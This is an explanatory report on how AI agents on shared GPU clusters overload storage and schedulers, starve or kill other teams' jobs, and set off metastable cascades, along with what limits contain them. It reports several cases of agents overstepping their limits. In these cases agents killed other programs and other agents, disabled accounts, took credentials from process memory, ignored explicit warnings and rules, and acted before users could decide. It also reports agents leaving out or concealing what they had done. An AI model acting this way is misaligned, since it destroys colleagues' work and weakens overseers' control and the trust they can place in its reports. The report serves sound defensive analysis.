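Administrators at the centre had to block a user every couple of weeks, so Huang and Liu built a tool that delays a job's file requests when the storage is busy. The log records the dates and reasons for the blocks, but not how much other users' work slowed down.

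Any user of the system may be the first to notice the slowdown. *Analysis of parallel I/O use on the UK national supercomputing service, ARCHER* (2019) explains that when operations exceed the rate a metadata server can sustain, any request from any application causes delays. TACC warned in October 2024 that, in the worst case, the file system can go down and every job on the machine may fail. Its examples of risky activity include running a few hundred Python jobs at once, because each one searches many folders for its libraries, and by that standard an agent's ordinary sweep is risky too.

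Administrators can also struggle to find out who is responsible. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, one bad batch of jobs can overload the shared storage. Aguilar and Peters reported in 2025 that Lustre gave administrators there no quick way to see which user was sending the requests.

The closest thing to a confirmed agent case comes from Isambard-AI. In their July 2026 talk on new patterns of use by people and agents on the machine, Gilham and colleagues listed things that had saturated its metadata server, including several ripgrep searches across the entire file system and programs that checked their own progress by testing whether output files existed. The talk gives no dates or request rates for these incidents and does not attribute each one to an agent. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* describes no particular incident, but it states that agents' many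 small file operations lead to "real slowdowns for everyone sharing the filesystem".

Stopping a search may not reduce the load on storage. When Gilham and colleagues killed some agents' tasks, the agents restarted them instantly, which made the problem harder to isolate.

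## How other teams' training runs are starved or killed

Agents can hold up another team's training run even when the scheduler and storage work properly. The agents' jobs may occupy the GPUs the run needs without breaking any rules. An agent may also stop the run directly by cancelling the wrong jobs or killing a program that is using a resource the agent is trying to use.

### Seven hundred idle GPUs and no free node

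The 64-GPU training run from the earlier example needs eight whole nodes, so it can't use free GPUs scattered across the cluster. If each GPU is free with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all eight GPUs in a node are free is p⁸. The table applies this formula to a cluster of 1,000 such nodes.

| Share of GPUs free | Free GPUs | Chance that a given node is wholly free | Expected number of wholly free nodes |
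|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 80% | 6,400 | 17% | 168 |
| 90% | 7,200 | 43% | 430 |

If the 800 free GPUs in the first row made up 100 whole nodes, they would be enough for twelve such runs. When they are scattered at random, there is almost never even one node with all its GPUs free, so the run would usually have to wait even though half the cluster is idle.

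A job that fills whole nodes releases all their GPUs together rather than at random, so a cluster that runs mostly large jobs does much better than the table suggests. A cluster running one-GPU trials, which make up many sweeps, can do worse. If a scheduler spreads 100 of these trials across 100 eight-GPU nodes, one to a node, 700 of the 800 GPUs are idle but no node is completely free.

A scheduler can avoid that problem by packing jobs, which means filling partly used nodes first. The same 100 trials then fit on 13 nodes and leave 87 free. By default, the standard Kubernetes scheduler favours nodes with the most spare processor and memory capacity, which tends to spread small jobs out, so administrators have to change a setting to make it pack them.

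Packing only affects where a job starts, and a scheduler normally can't move a job once it is running. The trials end at different times, so gaps appear again. To assemble eight nodes, the scheduler has to keep long jobs off them and wait for the last trial to finish. Suppose 64 one-GPU trials have an average of one hour left, with exponentially distributed remaining times. The average wait for the last one is then

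1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7 hours

GPUs whose trials finish early would be idle for a total of about 240 GPU-hours during that wait. A reservation ensures that the eight nodes eventually come free together, and backfill recovers some of the idle time by running short jobs in the gaps. Agents' jobs are often short enough for this. Zheng and colleagues report that at Harvard, the median agent job ran for 193 seconds and the median job from a person ran for 278.

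The scheduler can plan only with the time limits that jobs declare. If an agent requests 48 hours for every 20-minute trial, the scheduler treats those GPUs as busy for two days. By default, Slurm's backfill plans only one day ahead, so a large run that can't start within that day gets no reservation. New trials can then keep taking GPUs as they come free, and a steady supply of trials could keep the run waiting for days. SchedMD advises sites to make Slurm plan at least as far ahead as the longest time limit they allow, which prevents this but gives the controller more work.

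Many jobs also leave much of their GPU unused. On Harvard's cluster, 44% of jobs made light use of both the GPU's processing power and its memory, and only 21% made heavy use of both. These figures include people's jobs as well as agents'. Clusters usually allocate whole GPUs, so a trial that needs a tenth of one keeps other jobs off the rest. Zheng and colleagues add that the scheduler can't distinguish a job that needs an H200, a recent high-end GPU, from one that would run as well on a much older V100. An agent that requests the best hardware for a debugging run can delay a team that needs it. Agents also add to the shortage when they hold GPUs for unneeded work.

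### Half the cluster for a weekend

Fair-share should eventually push a group that overuses the cluster down the queue, but it reacts slowly. Slurm's classic formula, F = 2^(−U/S), compares a group's recent usage (U) with its assigned share (S). Suppose a group with a 10% share has used nothing lately, and on Friday evening its agent fills half of a busy cluster with trials. With the default half-life of a week, one day makes up only about 9% of recorded usage, so U rises gradually.

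| Time | U | F |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the burst | 0% | 1.00 |
| After one day | 4.7% | 0.72 |
| After two days | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| After a week | 25% | 0.18 |
| A week after the burst ends | 12.5% | 0.42 |

A group that has always used exactly its 10% share has a factor of 0.5. The agent's group therefore still ranks slightly above it on Sunday evening, after two days of holding half the cluster. The penalty affects only the jobs the agent's group submits the following week. Fair-share also only orders waiting jobs and never takes GPUs back from running ones.

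The formula works even less well when agents can use several accounts. In Slurm, an account is usually the project that a job's usage counts against, and a researcher who belongs to several projects can choose one for each job. Suppose a researcher's agents use 30% of the cluster, and each project has a 10% share. If all the jobs go to one project, F is 2^(−3), or 0.125. If the agents divide them equally among three projects, each has U = 10% and F = 0.5, four times as high. Dividing the jobs is legitimate if the work really belongs to all three projects. But an agent that picks whichever account starts its jobs soonest will get the same result, and the other members of all three projects will lose priority.

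A shared account causes the opposite problem. One agent's heavy use lowers the priority of everyone in the lab, and Slurm can't lower the priority of that agent alone because it has no record of which agent was responsible. It could do so if each agent had its own identity.

Agents can also crowd the test partition, which exists to keep waits short. Agents at Harvard send a larger share of their jobs there than people do. Zheng and colleagues also saw production workloads there, which aren't supposed to run on test nodes. Each agent's choice makes sense for its own task, but if the test nodes are full, a colleague about to launch a 64-GPU run has to wait for a five-minute test or skip it. If they skip it, a typo that the test would have caught could waste time on all 64 GPUs. The study doesn't measure how much longer people waited for the partition.

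### One evaluation to stop

In all these cases, the other team's run starts late but loses no work. An agent can do more damage by stopping a run already under way.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) describes a case in which a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation, which was running on a server and no longer producing useful results. The model ended it in a way that took down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

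A stop command can cancel more jobs than intended. Job management tools usually let users select jobs by name, label or owner as well as by number. A command that cancels every job whose name starts with "eval" will stop the intended job and all the others that match. The loss depends on how much each job had saved. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, but an evaluation that writes its results only at the end loses everything. If the command stops ten such evaluations after each has run on eight GPUs for six hours, it destroys 480 GPU-hours of work.

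Anthropic lists the case among several "reckless" actions, meaning that the model seems to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety constraints. After investigating, the company was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. On that finding, the incident was an accident, but a worse one than a typo because the model had been warned.

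Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Its tests had not shown clearly how severe such incidents could be, because long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in tests. The earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but staff gave them broader access and checked on them less often, so each mistake could do more harm. Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved, although it still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings.

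The model could make this mistake only because its account could stop other people's evaluations. Ordinary Slurm users can cancel only their own jobs, so the same command from an ordinary account would not have stopped anyone else's.

### Maths problems and a shared rate limit

凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's August risk report, describes a later case in which several agents running the model Mythos 5 were supposed to solve maths problems. Anthropic had accidentally put them in one environment, where they shared files, tools and a limit on calls to an outside service. Agents working independently then killed others while trying to avoid being killed themselves.

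According to 凤凰网, Anthropic did not explain how the agents did this but considered the behaviour consistent with taking destructive action to reach a goal that people had set. A shared limit on calls gives each agent a reason to want fewer other agents. If four agents divide the limit equally, each gets 25% of the calls, and killing one raises the others' share to 33% each. Agents that share one allocation of GPUs on a cluster are in much the same position.

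The episode could matter beyond one experimental model, because Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model for general use, as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, but these may well not cover a command as routine as killing a neighbouring process.

TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* describes a more dramatic experiment, in which Claude agents with conflicting tasks killed processes, disabled rival accounts and built self-replicating malware. The maths episode is more relevant to ordinary cluster work because the agents' tasks did not conflict, and they clashed only over resources that nobody had meant them to share.

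Anthropic's risk report rates the overall risk from misaligned models as low, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents will damage colleagues' work. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), the report's main misalignment scenario concerns intentional harm and explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Accidentally cancelling other teams' jobs with an overly broad command would probably count as an honest mistake.

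### 268 conflicts on one machine

The two Anthropic cases can't show how common such behaviour is. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it under controlled conditions, using 268 test cases in which an agent needs something that another program is already using. Its term for the failure is "destructive resource preemption". Unlike a scheduler, which preempts jobs by a rule the site has chosen, the agent decides for itself.

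In each case, an existing program does real work inside a container and holds a resource such as GPU memory, disk space or a network port. The agent then receives an ordinary request that needs the same resource. The team kept a case only if the requested task worked when the resource was free, failed or slowed down while the program held it, and worked again once it was released. The agent has the privileges to inspect, change or stop the program, but these don't reveal who owns it or whether anyone would mind. Xie and colleagues think a good agent would first try to do its task without affecting the program and, if it couldn't, would explain the conflict and let the user decide.

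The tests covered 17 models in three harnesses, making 30 combinations. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing program failed its health check. The lowest rate was 25.2%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and the highest was 61.2%, for Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness. Another model read the record of each run and found deliberate interference in 57.1% of them. This figure is higher because some agents interfered but failed to displace the program or to finish their own task.

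The kind of conflict made a large difference.

| Conflict | Deliberate interference | Task done, existing program failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs need the same name, path or port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| The agent can overwrite shared data without an error | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Another program holds a lock or lease | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Too little remains of a limited supply | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Sharing is possible but slows the work | 27.3% | 13.9% |

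Agents mostly left another program alone when they could make progress alongside it, even slowly. They were much more likely to interfere when it blocked them completely, such as by filling the GPU. In one example, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on "the available GPU" and found that a program serving a language model was using it. The agent killed that program to free the memory, started the training job, and reported only that training was running.

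These agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. In the runs where they reported a conflict to the user, they interfered before the user could decide 65.6% of the time, and stopped to let the user decide 19.4% of the time. The test harnesses didn't require approval for commands, which made it easy to act first and report afterwards.

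Some agents chose an action because it seemed mild. One paused another program's workers and resumed them later, calling this "less destructive" than the alternatives. That is true for many programs, but it may not be for a synchronous training run, where pausing one of 64 workers makes the other 63 wait. PyTorch normally aborts a stalled exchange between GPUs after ten minutes, so a longer pause could crash the whole run and send it back to its last checkpoint.

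In 31.9% of successful preemptions where the agent had interfered deliberately, its final message reported success but mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Xie and colleagues call this deceptive concealment. That may be too strong, since their definition requires only an omission, and an agent that considers deleting a lock file routine may leave it out for brevity. The omission has the same practical effect whether or not it is meant to deceive. Even a full report goes to the agent's own user, so the owner of the killed program may not find out until they notice that their results are missing.

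Adding a sentence that said the container was shared and asked the agent not to affect existing work reduced successful preemption by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2%. Explicit permission to stop local processes raised it by about 6 points. Both instructions changed how agents acted on the conflict but had little effect on whether they recognised it. The share of silent successes remained at about a third in every condition.

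The same model also made different decisions about interfering in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, in 17.9% of matched cases, although the harnesses' average rates of interference were almost equal. In one conflict over a fixed socket (a connection point for programs), the agent in Claude Code refused to stop the existing program without permission, while the agent in OpenCode sent it a signal to terminate. In another conflict, over processor time, the agent paused the other workers in Claude Code but only lowered their priority in OpenCode. Each combination usually had only one run per case, so some of this variation may be chance.

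### Whose jobs an agent can reach

The 44.5% figure can't be applied directly to other teams' jobs on a GPU cluster. Only ten of the 268 cases involve GPUs, and every case runs on a single machine with no scheduler. On a Slurm cluster, a job that needs a busy GPU waits in the queue, so the agent rarely encounters the program using it. Even when it does, Linux normally lets users stop only their own processes. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often incidents happen in practice. The 17 models tested also don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave better.

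The results apply more closely to systems without those protections. When agents share an account with each other or with the researcher who started them, they can all stop each other's work. Suppose a researcher has a 64-GPU training run in progress and asks an agent to clean up a failed sweep. If the agent cancels all jobs under the researcher's name, it cancels the training run too. A command that kills every Python process on a node also stops the run if one of its workers is on that node. Shared development machines, where several people often have administrator rights, are much more like the benchmark than managed clusters are.

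Permissions can also fail. In several cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview inspected the memory of running processes and found credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. At Harvard, agents that met a permission error sometimes retried the command under sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, but only for accounts that are allowed to use it, and ordinary cluster accounts are not.

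The Harvard study also counted potentially destructive commands over its 26 days.

| Command | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a process | 5,612 times, by 140 users | 24 times, by 8 users |
| Deleting files without confirmation | 23,655 times, by 235 users | 5,458 times, by 306 users |

Among users who killed any processes, agents killed an average of 40 and people an average of 3. The study doesn't record whose processes these were. Given the usual permissions, nearly all must have belonged to the user who killed them, and many were probably the agent's own stuck tests. People also tend to stop programs with a keyboard shortcut, which the monitor wouldn't count as a command. The figures are therefore poor evidence that agents kill other teams' jobs, but they do show that agents used a kill command about 216 times a day. Such a command could end a colleague's run if the two share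 an account, as people in some labs may.

Deletion can reach other people's work more easily, because labs often keep data in folders that every member can change. Zheng and colleagues found that when agents deleted a folder whose name was stored in a variable, the variable was empty in 3.5% of cases. The command then points to the top of the file system. Most Linux systems refuse to run that exact command, but if the agent adds an asterisk to delete the folder's contents, the system will delete everything the account has permission to remove. A training run that reads its data from the lab's folder would crash at the next missing file, and restarting from a checkpoint wouldn't help if the checkpoints were stored there too.

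## How one local failure spreads through the cluster

Failures spread most easily in systems that the sociologist Charles Perrow called tightly coupled in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The steps in these systems can't wait or change order, there are few spare resources, and trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A synchronous training run is tightly coupled because all 64 GPUs must finish each step together. In a loosely coupled workload, such as a batch of independent one-GPU trials, one trial can crash without affecting the others.

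Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways nobody anticipated will eventually have serious accidents. Shared clusters have many such interactions. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two clusters at Meta where one Ethernet network carries both the storage traffic and the scheduler's messages. A burst of file reads could therefore delay the heartbeats, the regular signals that show Slurm a node is alive, and make healthy nodes look dead.

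A cascade is a chain in which each failure causes the next. It often ends once somebody removes the first cause. A metastable failure continues even after that, because the overload keeps itself going. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and noted that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. The event that starts one is called the trigger, and the loop that keeps it going is called the sustaining effect. An administrator who fixes only the trigger may find that nothing improves.

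### Why the load stays at 560

The Coder Cafe's newsletter article *Metastable Failures* gives the standard example. A web application sends 280 queries a second to a database that can answer 300, and retries any query that isn't answered within one second. A network fault then holds up the queries for ten seconds. When it ends, at least 2,800 queries reach the database together, which is over nine seconds of work. New queries wait behind them for more than a second and time out, so the application sends each one again. This doubles the load to 560 queries a second, and the backlog grows by 260 a second even though the network has recovered.

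Here the network fault is the trigger and the retries are the sustaining effect. Without retries, the database would clear the 2,800 waiting queries in 140 seconds, using its spare capacity of 20 queries a second. When the application retries, the database still answers 300 queries a second, but nearly all the answers arrive after the queries have timed out.

The same 280 queries a second can therefore lead to two lasting outcomes, depending on the length of the fault. While the queue is short, answers arrive in time and there are no retries, but once it holds more than 300 queries, every query times out and the retries keep it full. A half-second fault would leave about 140 queries waiting. The database would still answer every query within the one-second limit and would clear the queue in seven seconds.

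If L is the normal load, C the capacity and r the number of retries per request, the system is sure to recover from a backlog on its own only if

L × (1 + r) < C

With one retry, the database in the example is safe only below 150 queries a second, and with three retries, only below 75. Above these limits it may run well for years, but a large enough trigger can make it fail.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, call this the vulnerable state and say that operators choose it all the time because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle. Even a fair amount of spare capacity may not prevent a lasting overload. In slides on the same work, Huang and colleagues describe a service that can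 handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Background work temporarily cuts its capacity to 600, retries double the load to 1,400, and the load stays at 1,400 after capacity returns to 1,000.

### A constructed cascade

The following cascade is invented but mostly uses mechanisms already described. The cluster has 1,000 GPUs in 125 nodes. Ten training runs use 64 GPUs each, all reading millions of separate image files, and 300 other GPUs are free for small jobs. The metadata server can handle 100,000 requests a second and normally receives 30,000.

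At one in the morning, an agent submits 2,000 one-GPU trials with a script whose data path is missing a folder name. Each trial spends 30 seconds loading its software, fails to find the data and exits. With 300 trials running at a time, ten fail every second. The script immediately resubmits each failed trial, so the queue never empties.

The controller on this cluster is slow to process jobs as they end, as Harvard's was in May 2020. Within minutes, everyone's commands take longer than ten seconds and time out. Twenty other agents are monitoring their own users' jobs, and their harnesses immediately repeat each failed query. After that, cancelling the 2,000 trials may not free the scheduler, because the repeated queries also load it.

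The 20 agents can't get a reply about their jobs, so they look for output files instead. Each one searches its group's results folders at 2,000 metadata requests a second, or 40,000 for all 20. The failing trials add another 50,000, because each start needs about 5,000 requests to load the software libraries. With the normal 30,000, the total is 120,000 requests a second, more than the server can handle. Every file request slows down, and the server eventually runs out of memory and takes ten minutes to restart.

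After a few seconds, the training runs use up their preloaded data and stall. A health check on each node tries to read a file from the shared storage every five minutes. The check fails on all 125 nodes, so the scheduler takes them out of service and requeues their jobs, although none of the nodes is broken.

When the storage returns, the nodes pass the check and the ten training runs restart together. If each of their 80 nodes reads a full 100-gigabyte checkpoint, the storage has to deliver 8 terabytes. This takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second, but over eight minutes at 16% of that speed. A little more traffic could push the loading time past PyTorch's ten-minute limit, which would crash the runs and make them start loading again. By this point, the missing folder name has wasted about 430 GPU-hours across the training runs in lost work and idle time, assuming hourly checkpoints.

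| Step | Passes the failure on only if | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The script resubmits failed trials | The error is permanent and nothing limits the retries | Running one trial first; a cap on retries |
| Failed trials slow the scheduler | Jobs end faster than the controller can process them | A cap on one user's running jobs; one scheduling pass for many events |
| Other agents repeat their queries | Queries and repeats together exceed the controller's capacity | Longer waits between attempts; one query for all of an agent's jobs |
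| Searches and trials overload the storage | The metadata server stops, not just slows | Software packed into a single file; a fixed location for each result |
| Training runs stall | The outage outlasts the data already in memory | A copy of the data on each node |
| The health check removes nodes | The check counts a storage fault as a node fault | A rule that pauses removals when many nodes fail the same check together |
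| The runs restart together | Loading takes longer than the time-out | Staggered restarts |

The storage step is probably the least likely. A saturated metadata server usually makes requests several times slower, which delays training but doesn't stop it. Slower storage also makes each trial take longer to load its software and fail, so fewer new trials start, which partly limits the slowdown.

If each of the seven steps had an independent 50% chance of passing the failure on, the whole cascade would happen less than 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it would happen about 48% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, since a busy night reduces spare capacity in both the scheduler and the storage. A cascade that stops halfway can still do a lot of damage.

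### Twenty-two metastable failures

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often metastable failures occur. They identified 21 cases, including four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures.

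Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes and undetected bugs, accounted for around 45% of the triggers. Load spikes contributed to around 35% of incidents, and 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained over half of the failures, and others persisted because of resource-intensive error handling or competition for locks like those in Slurm's controller. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover, for example by dropping requests.

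These figures cover only failures serious enough for a company to publish a report, so they don't show how often a typical system fails this way. Some reports lacked detail, and the team marks those cases as only plausibly metastable. The finding about retries is still the most useful for a cluster, because every agent harness and many job scripts contain some form of retry.

Huang and colleagues also found that a sustaining effect can work by reducing capacity, as garbage collection did at Twitter. Garbage collection is the routine process by which a program frees memory it no longer needs. A cluster that keeps taking healthy nodes out of service has the same kind of problem, because fewer machines must handle the same load.

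### The OpenAI outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its video generator Sora. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the company had installed the service to make its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters more reliable. A configuration mistake made every node send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. Doubling the number of nodes would therefore roughly quadruple the load. A test cluster a tenth the size of a real one would have only about a hundredth of the load, so it isn't surprising that the tests found nothing.

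The programs already running on the nodes could mostly work without the API servers, but they needed the name service to find one another, and the name service depended on the API servers. Each node cached recent results from the name service, which hid the problem for about 20 minutes while the rollout continued. When the cached results expired, all the nodes had to query the name service again, which put even more load on the API servers.

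Engineers received an alert at 3:13 p.m. and identified the cause at 3:16, the same minute that customers first noticed problems. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. The fix took over four hours because the monitoring service had overloaded the API servers that the engineers needed to remove it. The engineers regained control by shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface and adding API servers. Some clusters then stayed degraded because many services were downloading what they needed at the same time, much like the training runs that restart together in the constructed cascade.

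This was clearly a cascade, but not a textbook metastable failure, because the monitoring service kept sending requests until the engineers removed it. Being locked out had much the same effect, since the engineers couldn't fix the problem while locked out, even once they knew the cause. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with permission to install software on every node could make the same mistake, and a small test would be just as unlikely to reveal it.

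### One job and 548 preemptions

The Meta study shows how automatic recovery can spread a failure even when the scheduler works as designed. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of records from the two Slurm clusters, which had about 24,000 GPUs and ran 4 million jobs. Hardware failures hit 0.2% of jobs on the larger cluster, but these jobs used 18.7% of the GPU time. Large jobs are more likely to have a machine fail because they use more machines. On average, a 1,024-GPU job ran for 7.9 hours before a failure.

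After such a failure, Slurm automatically put the job back in the queue. Large jobs usually had high priority, so Slurm often preempted small ones to make room. In the worst case, one 1,024-GPU job failed and returned to the queue 35 times. These restarts caused 548 preemptions, about 16 each, and the preempted jobs held over 7,000 GPUs in total. If each preempted job lost half an hour of work, other users would have lost about 3,500 GPU-hours.

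On the larger cluster, preemptions of this kind accounted for 16% of the computing work lost to hardware failures. The estimate assumes every job saved a checkpoint hourly, which was typical of larger jobs. Most of the preempted jobs were much smaller, and if they saved less often, the true share was higher. The estimate also leaves out GPUs that sat idle because they were scattered across the cluster.

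On Meta's clusters, a job could be preempted only after running for two hours, and health checks every five minutes removed faulty nodes so that a restarted job wouldn't land on them again. When a check found one of the most serious faults, such as a missing connection to shared storage, it removed the node at once, and every job on it was rescheduled. After Meta added a check for missing storage connections in spring 2024, they became a leading recorded cause of failure on the larger cluster. Kokolis and colleagues reasonably think that new checks mostly reveal faults that were already there. But some connections fail because of a fault in the shared storage or network, and removing the node doesn't fix that.

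The error message may also point to the wrong cause. In one case the study describes, a worker gets stuck loading data, and the other workers report a time-out although they are working normally. An engineer or agent that reads only the healthy workers' logs might blame the network between the GPUs and restart the run, which would then load data from the same slow storage.

### What the mathematics predicts

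Testing a real system for metastability is difficult because there are too many combinations of settings to test without first narrowing them down, as Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*. Three recent analyses use models to try to narrow them down.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a server that completes ten requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients give up after nine seconds and retry up to three times. In a simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue filled up and was still full 600 seconds later. When the team lowered the arrival rate after the spike to eight requests a second, the queue soon emptied.

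The time-out explains most of this. At ten requests a second, a queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear, so clients further back time out and retry. The model predicts that raising the limit on queue length increases the risk, because a queue capped below the danger point rejects excess requests and recovers. An administrator who raises Slurm's limit on job records to stop rejections might therefore make an overload harder to escape. Shorter time-outs also slow recovery, which matters for harnesses that have short command time-outs.

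Low average load doesn't guarantee safety. In another of the team's models, one server passes requests to a second, which can complete 2.8 a second, while only 0.5 a second arrive from outside. Up to five retries at the first server and three at the second can turn one request into 15 or more, enough to overwhelm the second server. In theory a full queue in these models always empties eventually, but this model took about 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to settle into its long-run behaviour, which is too long to wait in practice.

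*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model, a metastable failure requires a feedback loop, meaning that some part of the system depends on its own earlier state. A loop alone isn't enough, since an ordinary queue has one and still empties. In the paper's main example, a server handles three requests per round, and clients send copies once more than four are left waiting. The queue clears after a burst of eight requests. After a burst of ten, the server completes three requests each round and the clients send three copies, so the queue never shrinks, even if no new requests arrive.

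Their model also predicts two behaviours that a search for load spikes would miss. A system can oscillate indefinitely, which the team has observed in its own data centres. A particular sequence of inputs can also start a failure even if no single input is unusually large.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these loops to components that each work properly alone but disrupt one another during recovery. In one case it describes, a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users ran a program that kept a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, others became overloaded and missed their heartbeats, so the program put them to sleep and woke replacements. Because waking took longer than going to sleep, the remaining servers became even more overloaded and missed their own heartbeats. The cycle continued after the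 crashed servers had recovered.

This closely resembles the health-check step in the constructed cascade. The program had to act on a missing signal, which could mean either a dead machine or a slow one. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) finds the same ambiguity throughout data centres, from the links inside a server to Kubernetes. Borrill is promoting a network protocol designed to address it, but the point doesn't depend on that protocol.

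For the gaming platform, Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose changing only the timing, so that the program waits long enough for all the replacements to wake up before it puts a silent server to sleep. They prove that, under their assumptions, the number of active servers then returns to the minimum and stays there. On a GPU cluster, an equivalent rule would keep suspect nodes in service until others were ready, though this would be a bad idea for a node whose faulty GPU corrupts results.

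Exponential backoff eliminates the retry failure in the 2026 model, but it did little for large numbers of independent clients in Brooker's simulations. The results probably differ because the kind of overload differs. In the 2026 model, the server can handle 35 requests per step and receives only 30 new ones, so postponing retries gives it time to catch up. If new requests alone exceed capacity, postponing retries only delays the excess. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer that the server answer new requests before retries, which avoids the delay that backoff adds.

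### What agents change

Agents can make a failure easier to start and harder to stop. A person whose command times out might try again five minutes later, so 200 people would send less than one query a second. If 200 agents each wait ten seconds for a reply, pause for one second and try again, they send about 18 a second. People also give up and go home, which can reduce the load enough for the system to recover. An agent running overnight keeps retrying unless its harness gives up too.

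OpenAI's engineers knew the cause within minutes but needed hours to complete the repair, so faster diagnosis by an agent wouldn't have helped much. An agent would have helped more by stopping the rollout during the seven minutes between the first alert and the service reaching the last clusters.

When agents are similar, their load arrives at the same time, as happened when groups of identical agents kept switching between the same two servers. This could produce the kind of regular input pattern that is a possible trigger in the 2025 model.

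The most important change may be that agents try to fix the problem. A simple script that can't reach the scheduler just repeats its query. An agent may also read logs, check the state of nodes, search for output files, rebuild its software environment and submit a test job. Each step is sensible, but many use the services that are already overloaded. If an agent normally sends one command a minute to a shared service and sends four a minute when something goes wrong, the load is the same as if it retried each command three times. By the formula above, the service is then sure to recover only if its normal load is below a quarter of its capacity.

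Isambard-AI's administrators killed agents' tasks and the agents restarted them, so each side undid what the other had done. This fits the 2026 analysis's description of a loop in which two parts disturb each other as they try to recover.

Agents can also stop a cascade. In the constructed example, an agent that reads the error message and corrects the missing folder name stops it at the first step. The Harvard data give some reason to expect such repairs, since agents nearly always changed their memory request after running out of memory. Whether attempting a repair helps or harms depends largely on where the fault is. An agent can fix its own script, but if the fault is in the shared storage, 50 agents investigating it separately mostly add load.

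None of the incidents described so far is a cluster-wide cascade that an AI agent is known to have started. The closest case, the searches on Isambard-AI, stayed within one service and may not all have come from agents. The lack of a known case is fairly weak evidence that such cascades don't happen, because research clusters usually publish only a short outage notice. Huang and colleagues needed detailed reports to find their 21 public cases, and most of those reports came from companies with many paying customers to answer to.

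## Which limits contain a runaway and what each one misses

The instructions in an agent's prompt are the first control on a runaway in a shared cluster. If they fail, checks in the harness may stop it, then limits in the scheduler and the storage, and finally a person. Each control misses some failures that another catches, so a site needs several.

### Instructions, and training on a login node

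Many sites ask users to keep a text file of rules, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the model's input at the start of a session. NCAR's sample file forbids recursive searches from shared top-level folders, tight polling loops and compiling with unlimited parallelism. The sample from CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, forbids checking the queue in a loop. These files take almost no effort to set up, and they can include rules that are hard to turn into code, such as asking the user when a search might touch a large folder.

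A rule in a prompt only changes how likely an agent is to run a command; the command remains available. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the research brief prohibited the agent from training on a login node, but early in the project it tried to anyway, either once or twice (the paper's appendix gives both counts). The researchers then added a wrapper script that made training commands fail unless they came from inside a Slurm job, and they list the problem as fixed. This was one agent on one project, so it can't give a failure rate.

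The same team stopped the agent from polling mainly by instructing it to end its turn after submitting a job. They also wrote a small program that watched the job's log and woke the agent when the job ended, so the agent no longer needed to poll. Instructions probably work best when following them doesn't interfere with the task. In the ClashBench tests, where following them often did interfere, asking agents not to affect existing work reduced successful preemption by only about 6 percentage points.

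Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, found that a plain statement of the rules can be enough for a simple task. They asked Claude Code to write job submissions that met five requirements, twice each. It got all ten right with only the site's documentation, and all ten right with their policy-checking tool. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, which would be far too high for a cluster that receives thousands of submissions a day.

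### Checks in the harness

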